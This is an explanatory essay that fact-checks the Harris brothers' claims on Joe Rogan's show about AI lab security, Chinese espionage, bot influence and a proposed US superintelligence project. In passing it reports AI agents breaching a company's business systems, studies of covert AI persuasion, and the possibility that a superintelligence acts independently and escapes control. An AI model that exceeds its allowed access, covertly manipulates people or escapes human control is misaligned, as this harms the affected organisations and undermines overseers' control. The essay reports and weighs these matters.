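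This breach may have exposed valuable algorithmic ideas, since researchers would be likely to discuss them on an internal forum. Lab researchers told the Harrises that some individual insights would let a rival train models ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. But no one has shown that China obtained any from this breach.

The brothers' other public examples do involve China. In one, a hacking group sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees. OpenAI disclosed the attempt in October 2024 and said it had failed. In another, state-backed hackers obtained a Microsoft key that opened sensitive data on the company's cloud servers. On the show, Jeremie talked about Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation inside American phone networks that exploited access built in for law enforcement. He said some people thought it had gone on for a year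 or two before anyone discovered it. The Microsoft and Salt Typhoon cases show that Chinese hackers can get into large, well-funded companies and stay there, but not that they took anything from an AI lab.

The White House has since accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation, according to The Next Web. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which can transfer much of its ability but doesn't reveal its weights or training methods. If anything, the accusation counts slightly against the strongest version of the brothers' claim, because a company that already had a model's weights would have little reason to distill it. The Chinese state could still have stolen weights that it hasn't shared with Chinese companies.

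### How well protected are the labs?

The labs' defences are easier to assess than the number of undetected thefts. The usual measure is RAND's 2024 scale of five security levels. SL1 is meant to stop amateurs, SL2 to stop professionals looking for easy targets, and SL3 to stop organised criminals, terrorists and insiders. SL4 is meant to stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies, and SL5 to stop even their top-priority operations. To reach SL5, a lab must, among other things, keep its model weights on a completely isolated network, disable most communication at the hardware level and formally verify its key components.

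Intelligence officials told Harris and Harris that SL3 and SL4 are harder to separate than they look, because states often train or back criminal groups. The scale is also designed around protecting model weights, so a lab at SL5 could still lose its best ideas through a short conversation.

One security expert who often works with the labs told the brothers that the next generation of models might already need SL4, and thought it would take at least one and a half to two years to get there, with a "massive investment". On that estimate, a lab that started when the report was published in April 2025 would have reached SL4 between October 2026 and April 2027 at the earliest. The expert also said that getting from SL4 to SL5 would almost certainly require new data centres, and several other specialists told them the same. A former Mossad hacker said that even people who have read RAND's recommendations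 and understand cybersecurity underestimate how hard SL5 would be.

The labs' statements about their own security broadly support the brothers, although OpenAI called their criticisms outdated in 2025. When Anthropic tightened its protections in May 2025, it said in its published policy that they were not meant to stop state hacking programmes that specifically target the company. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, but such an expensive step suggests that Anthropic did not think its security was already good enough.

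Two incidents in October 2026 also showed weaknesses. Researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet, October 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its programme for reporting flaws, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards. Cathedral is not a foreign state and its agents didn't reach a model, but a state could spend far longer than 12 hours on an attack.

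The other incident is closer to the story of the wooden seal. Police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to *OpenAI employee arrested* (TechSpot, October 2026), and the engineer has pleaded not guilty. Even if the accusation is true, it doesn't show whether a foreign government was involved.

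### Researchers with family in China

About an hour into the show, Jeremie said that a double-digit percentage of employees at America's top labs are Chinese nationals or have ties to mainland China. The report has no firmer number. It quotes a senior researcher at one lab, who said that well over half of researchers were foreign-born and that a "pretty high portion" of employees were Chinese nationals.

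The brothers worry about coercion. Intelligence professionals told them that Chinese security services start small, for example by limiting a relative's healthcare or career, then move on to seizing property, imprisoning relatives and physically intimidating people in the United States. The brothers said this also happens to some American citizens of Chinese origin. Jeremie told Rogan that nobody suffers more from it than Chinese people abroad, who he said have made amazing contributions to American AI.

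The brothers' most vivid example changed between their report and the show. In the report, a former national security executive recalls that when a power cut took down the internet at Berkeley, the Chinese students in one dormitory panicked because they had to check in at set times, and if they didn't, a mother's insulin might not arrive. On the show, Jeremie added that they also had to tell a Party handler everything they had seen and heard. Rogan took this second-hand story about students to mean that Chinese nationals working in AI labs have to check in with the Party, and neither brother corrected him.

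It is well documented that Beijing pressures people abroad through their relatives, but not that it does this to researchers at frontier labs. The brothers' closest example is the unpublished Google research, and they don't say how China got it. In the Justice Department's account, Ding seems to have had business ambitions of his own. He courted investors and applied to a Chinese government talent programme. Asking where his family lived might not have revealed much, but checking for outside jobs and large uploads would have.

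The case against screening people by their ties to China is strong. Nearly everyone it catches will be innocent, and the United States has tried something similar. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative to combat economic espionage. Many of its cases against academics turned out to be about undeclared Chinese funding or posts. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, and a judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee. The department ended the programme after complaints that it treated scientists of Chinese descent as suspects. Researchers who feel like suspects can also leave, possibly for China, and take their knowledge with them. Nathan Labenz objected in The Cognitive Revolution that the security the brothers describe would require compromising core American values.

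The brothers acknowledge a direct trade-off between security and talent. They propose expanding a programme that lets US national laboratories hire foreigners, and replacing slow government clearances with faster and more thorough private checks. Edouard told Rogan they had heard from at least two people that even a top secret clearance doesn't involve looking at foreign-language sources. Better checks on individuals would be fairer than suspicion of a whole group.

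But the proposal also includes monitoring employees' communications and inspecting their personal phones. Labs could dismiss people based on the checks without facing wrongful termination lawsuits, so anyone dismissed by mistake would lose a legal remedy. The brothers don't estimate how many spies these measures would catch or how many good researchers they would drive away.

### Bots and persuasion

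The brothers think foreign states are also trying to influence public opinion. Jeremie described "audience capture", in which bots gradually steer a prominent person towards a position through comments and votes. Edouard said a couple of people with big accounts on X had told them social media had become harder to deal with over the previous two years, around the time AI became able to write like a person. That is a reason to investigate, but people have found social media unpleasant for many other reasons.

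Rogan then said that a former FBI analyst thought Twitter was about 80% bots, and Jeremie repeated the figure without questioning it. It matches an estimate that Dan Woods, a security executive who used to work for the FBI, gave the press in 2022. Other estimates that year were far lower. Twitter, which had a commercial interest in a low number, said that fewer than 5% of its daily users were fake or spam accounts. Elon Musk would have benefited from a high number because he was trying to get out of buying the company, but two firms that analysed the accounts for him estimated about 5% and 11%.

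A few minutes later Rogan applied the 80% figure to online arguments. The share of arguments that come from fake accounts can differ from the share of accounts that are fake, because a few busy accounts can write most of the posts and many fake accounts write nothing. The brothers also said that nobody can now tell a good bot from a human, and if that is true, nobody can know that the share is 80%.

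Jeremie's concerns about AI persuasion have stronger support. He worried that OpenAI had recently stopped assessing how persuasive its models are as part of its safety framework, and that labs could train models to persuade by letting them practise on real people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

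*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) tested the kind of gradual, hidden influence that "audience capture" would require. In the experiment, 3,160 people were given a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly. The experiment didn't test whether a crowd of fake admirers could influence a celebrity, who may care more about applause than an ordinary user does about a chatbot's opinion. But it is the closest test so far, and its result is evidence against the theory.

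Foreign governments do use these tools. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns (*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, The Record). The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, apparently staffed by locals who didn't know who they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. The Iranians invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names. They also posted AI-written comments on social media, the method that most worried Jeremie, but the comments appeared to attract little attention.

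Edouard would probably reply that these are only the campaigns somebody caught. He told Rogan that states run influence operations at thirty levels at once and that even the best defenders stop only the first ten or so. He gave no source for either number.

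## What national project did they propose, and does the race with China justify it?

The brothers think defence alone can no more protect a superintelligence project than it can stop bots. Harris and Harris wanted the United States to act against rival projects from the first day. Their argument has four steps:

1. Whoever first builds and controls superintelligence gains a decisive, possibly permanent, advantage.
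2. China spies on American labs, but US agencies can't legally do the same. An advance at an American lab may therefore reach China's military before it reaches the US government.
3. So America has no real lead until it secures its labs.
4. It should therefore delay China, secure its own research, and only then push on towards superintelligence.

The first step depends heavily on whether a country could control a superintelligence. Edouard told Nathan Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution that with today's methods, it isn't clear one would give a country much of an advantage, because it would act independently. Jeremie told Rogan that, judging by the evidence, the odds that anyone could control one are about fifty-fifty. So building one first may not benefit either country.

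The claim that America has no lead is too strong. A thief who copies a model's weights still needs chips to run it, and the brothers wrote in their own report that America could get better results from the same stolen model by running it on more chips. But good security wouldn't guarantee a lead. They credit DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, with three techniques that together made training more than ten times as efficient, and don't suggest that it stole them.

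Taken literally, the last step means American labs should stop advancing until they are secure. Jeremie compared the labs to a motorboat speeding up to escape a surfer it is towing. But the brothers never ask for a pause, and elsewhere they write about an "imperative for speed".

Edouard told Labenz that most of their security measures are needed with or without a national project. The case for the project itself therefore depends on the claim that companies can't do the job alone, and the brothers have decent reasons for thinking so. Investors don't pay for protection against foreign armies, only intelligence agencies know the most advanced methods of attack, and a private company can't run operations against China.

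### The design

Jeremie and Edouard Harris proposed building new data centres on undeveloped land far from cities, where spies would find it harder to watch or get in and an attack would hurt fewer people. Teams looking into upgrading existing sites had so far concluded that it wouldn't work. Researchers would have to leave San Francisco and live under close surveillance, which the brothers expected many to accept because they see their work as a calling. Nobody the brothers interviewed thought the project could stay secret, since it would use so much power.

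If one department oversees the project, the Harrises think it will probably have to be the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, security and nuclear non-proliferation. Most of the specialists they asked, including some in government, doubted that the government could run such a project day to day. So the department would oversee security, control and the chain of command, while the AI companies did the building.

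The project would cost significantly more each year than the $300 billion the big cloud companies expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025, a sum equal to nearly a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. Private investors would keep paying for more capable AI in return for profits from any models the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, control and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund.

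A weakness of this arrangement is that the people funding capabilities earn more if the project moves faster, while the people responsible for slowing it down depend on Congress for their budget. The brothers ask for funding that doesn't expire each year, which would help, but Congress would still have to approve it.

The chain of command is the least finished part of their proposal. As with nuclear weapons, the Harrises want several people, perhaps from different parts of government, to approve any major decision. They also want researchers to report directly to the overseers, protection for whistleblowers, and a rule that nobody may use a dangerously persuasive model alone. But they don't specify how many people must approve a decision or which decisions count as major. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because someone with a superintelligence can ask it for anything, while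 an officer with a missile only decides whether to launch it and where to aim.

Rogan objected that someone could capture the overseers too. Edouard agreed that "anything can be captured" and said the test was whether America could credibly do better than China. That is a low standard for what the Harrises call the most powerful technology ever created. They set a higher one in their report, where they say the project fails if its leaders use their power against American ideals.

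### Sites, parts and power

The brothers estimated that physical sabotage costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put the $2 billion data centre they visited out of action for more than six months, and that protection would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. When Edouard told the story to Labenz, he called it a $10 billion site and put the outage at about a year.

Such an attack could also lead to theft. If a rival destroys the secure site, the project must stop work or move to a less secure one, where the rival can steal the weights. The Harrises concluded that in a race, protecting a model from theft also requires protecting the building from attack.

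Most transformer substations contain Chinese components, and some data centre parts come only from China. The brothers expect China to delay deliveries quietly if the race intensifies. They also fear hidden back doors, but they cite only one Christian Broadcasting Network story for the claim that Chinese transformers have contained them. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence is to control the whole supply chain, from the mine to final assembly, which would take years.

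Taiwan is the other weak point. A chip plant etches the processors, and a packaging plant then joins them to memory. Harris and Harris estimated that the Arizona plant of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, could produce enough processors for 11.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips a year if it made nothing else. Those chips would need about 20 gigawatts of power, four times as much as the largest site they considered. But almost all of TSMC's packaging was in Taiwan. They put packaging capacity at about 11 million H100s a year, which is probably too high, because they assumed that as many H100s fit on a wafer at the packaging stage as at the etching stage. A packaged H100 takes up more room because it has memory beside the processor. Packaging is therefore probably an even tighter bottleneck than they thought, which strengthens their point.

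On the show, Jeremie called the return of TSMC's manufacturing to America one of the best recent developments. He was less sure about tariffs, calling them a "very mixed bag", according to the transcript in Speak. He liked that they push companies to manufacture in America, and he admired the Trump administration's willingness to make big moves. But tariffs also raise the price of parts that America can't yet make, and the brothers said data centres need a lot of those.

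They recommended natural gas for power. A new plant takes five to seven years to build, but Jeremie told Rogan that a data centre company had said it would take two if the government waived every regulation. The written version adds the condition that supply bottlenecks are also cleared. Deregulation alone wouldn't have been enough, because gas turbines were already sold out and the Harrises didn't expect that to change in time for the 2027 training runs.

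Jeremie also proposed a time limit on lawsuits against energy projects and data centres. People could still object, but "this conversation has a clock on it". This is reasonable whoever is suing. The brothers also blamed foreign money. In their report, former counterintelligence and special operations staff say that Chinese entities fund some environmental groups through intermediaries, without the groups' knowledge. Edouard went further on the show, telling Rogan that, as far as some state officials could tell, every protest group opposing an energy project had funding traceable to hostile states. He softened this claim a few minutes later, and he never named a group or a payment.

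Their views on security had become more practical by the time of the show. Jeremie said there were ways to get "a really good eighty twenty", meaning most of the protection for a fraction of the delay, partly by using equipment that China is less likely to have tampered with. The details are redacted. He and Edouard told Labenz that the aim was to make attacks require enough resources that America could notice them, identify the attacker and retaliate.

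The schedule is a bigger problem. If superintelligence comes in 2027, which the brothers thought plausible, most of this will arrive too late. A data centre takes well over a year to build, new chip designs take longer, and the Arizona packaging plant they describe was due in 2028. They admit that some of the infrastructure might not matter if superintelligence comes within about two years. The full project makes most sense if superintelligence comes a few years later than they forecast.

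### Is China racing?

Jeremie and Edouard Harris treat a Chinese investment of $275 billion in AI infrastructure as the clearest sign that China is in the race: "Anybody who drops a quarter trillion dollars is serious."

In January 2025, the Bank of China, a state-owned commercial bank, promised at least 1 trillion yuan of financial support to the AI industry over five years. The support includes loans and covers the whole industry, not just data centres. At the market rate of about 7.3 yuan to the dollar, 1 trillion yuan is $137 billion. The brothers got $275 billion by using a purchasing power parity rate of 3.64 yuan to the dollar, which adjusts for lower prices in China.

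The adjustment makes sense for Chinese wages, buildings and electricity, but not for imported chips, which cost China at least as much as anyone else. Jeremie conceded to Labenz that it was "a balance". Spread over five years, the money comes to $27 billion a year at the market rate or $55 billion at the brothers' rate, while the American cloud companies' $300 billion was for one year. The Chinese figure shows that China takes AI seriously, but not that it had started a superintelligence project.

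Their other evidence is that DeepSeek reportedly took some employees' passports, and that investors had to go through a provincial Communist Party committee first. But Edouard thought DeepSeek had little connection to the Party before the end of 2024, so it apparently became one of China's best labs without being part of a national plan.

Labenz suggested that a country racing for superintelligence wouldn't give its best models away. Jeremie replied that nobody outside knows what else is on Chinese servers, and that the Party must now approve what DeepSeek releases. The Party might want to undercut American companies, or to win the public's trust in models that could later contain back doors. All of this is possible, but if releasing models and withholding them both count as signs of a race, we can't learn much from the releases.

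China's stated policy since then has mostly been about using AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for spreading AI through the economy, including putting AI agents and smart devices in over 70% of their potential uses by 2027. Some companies are more ambitious, and Alibaba's chief executive said a month later that the company was working towards superintelligence. Chinese companies are clearly in that race, but the evidence that the government is in it too is much weaker.

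### Sabotage and speed

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published a month before the brothers' report, argues that a national project might provoke the attacks it is supposed to survive. A state close to superintelligence threatens its rivals' survival, so they will sabotage it, first with covert cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing its data centres. If every state knows this, none has much reason to race to superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think a Manhattan Project for AI would upset the balance.

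Rogan himself pointed out that if America does that to China, China will do it to America. Jeremie answered that China can already damage American infrastructure far more easily than America can damage China's, so deterrence is one-sided until America catches up. The Harrises added that a private lab close to superintelligence would provoke China just as much.

The second reply is good. The first is harder to check because it relies on unnamed operators, and Edouard's main example of successful sabotage was Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts generally attribute to the United States and Israel. It damaged Iranian centrifuges while showing plant staff normal readings. Even if Jeremie is right about the imbalance, it is a reason to reach parity, which Hendrycks and colleagues could accept, but not to go on and build superintelligence.

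Stuxnet also raises two problems for the brothers' strategy. It destroyed about a thousand centrifuges, but Iran had largely recovered within about a year, so sabotage may not delay a program for long. Edouard admired how much the damage looked like an accident, but a victim has to know who attacked it in order to retaliate. If the best attacks look like accidents, the threat of retaliation won't deter them.

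Labenz also worried that reckless racing makes loss of control more likely. The Harrises replied that a longer lead gives America more time to learn how to control AI. This works only if America uses the time for that, and the leader of a race always has a reason not to slow down. The Harrises do want a project that can halt, and they recommend building the narrowest useful tools until researchers can control something broader.

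Labenz hoped that one lab's leader could start a wider slowdown by stepping back. Edouard thought this might work if the leader published frightening test results, while Jeremie expected it to intensify the race. Anthropic's training delay of November 2026 was a mild version of this idea. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This suggests that a single company can't delay them much unless others follow.

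### Could the two countries make a deal?

The brothers dismissed cooperation for now because no national security professional they had spoken to took it seriously. These professionals know a lot about how China breaks agreements, but their job is to plan for conflict, so asking only them may bias the answer against cooperation.

Harris and Harris gave two examples of why America can't trust its rivals. China is expanding its nuclear arsenal and won't discuss it, and Russia began violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in the mid-2000s. The treaty is a poor example. The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it while inspectors checked, and the violations the Harrises describe came after inspections ended in 2001. This suggests that agreements between enemies can work while compliance is being inspected.

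AI is harder to check than missiles. Jeremie asked how China could prove that it was building safeguards into its training runs without giving America access to all its computers. One proposal is to put tamper-proof hardware on AI chips that reports what the chips are doing or shuts them down. He didn't expect this by 2027, and people who break into such devices for a living told him and Edouard it probably wouldn't work. The brothers still wanted a national project to develop it, and hoped that more capable AI would speed up the work.

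They also wrote that if America could see what China was doing, it would gain "the choice not to build superintelligence at all" should control look unlikely. Jeremie told Rogan that slowing China could give America the same choice. Labenz would start with trust instead, because he thinks people have more in common with the Chinese than with AI. He admitted this might be naive. Both approaches need a way to verify what the other side is doing, and the brothers' approach also needs China to tolerate sabotage while America decides whether to build superintelligence.

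### What the two governments have done since

America has no publicly known superintelligence project. If the brothers' sources are right that nobody could hide one, it probably has no secret one on that scale either. The closest thing is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy runs it, as the brothers would have predicted, but it is meant to use AI and government supercomputers for scientific research. The frontier labs remain private companies, and Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026.

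The government has done much of what they wanted on infrastructure. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for faster permits, security standards for sensitive data centres, and keeping foreign adversaries' technology out of AI infrastructure. The Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for private companies to build data centres on. In December 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would cut the time for filing many environmental lawsuits from six years to 150 days.

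US policy has often gone against Harris and Harris's advice on delaying China. They wanted to replace the blacklist of Chinese companies with a short list of approved buyers, because blacklisted firms simply set up new subsidiaries. They described two Chinese chip factories, one blacklisted and one not, joined by a bridge for passing wafers between them. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones, then suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce. In December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers its H200, a more powerful chip than China could legally buy before. DeepSeek's founder had said in 2024 that his company's problem was access to chips, not money, so Trump's decision eased the restriction that seemed to hurt most.

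In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026). The bill has not become law.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft covers running restricted models overseas but not using them through a website or app. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026) reports that exporters must register in advance until the final list takes effect. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. The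 draft fits Jeremie's view that the state decides what Chinese labs may share, but a government can protect valuable technology without racing to build superintelligence.
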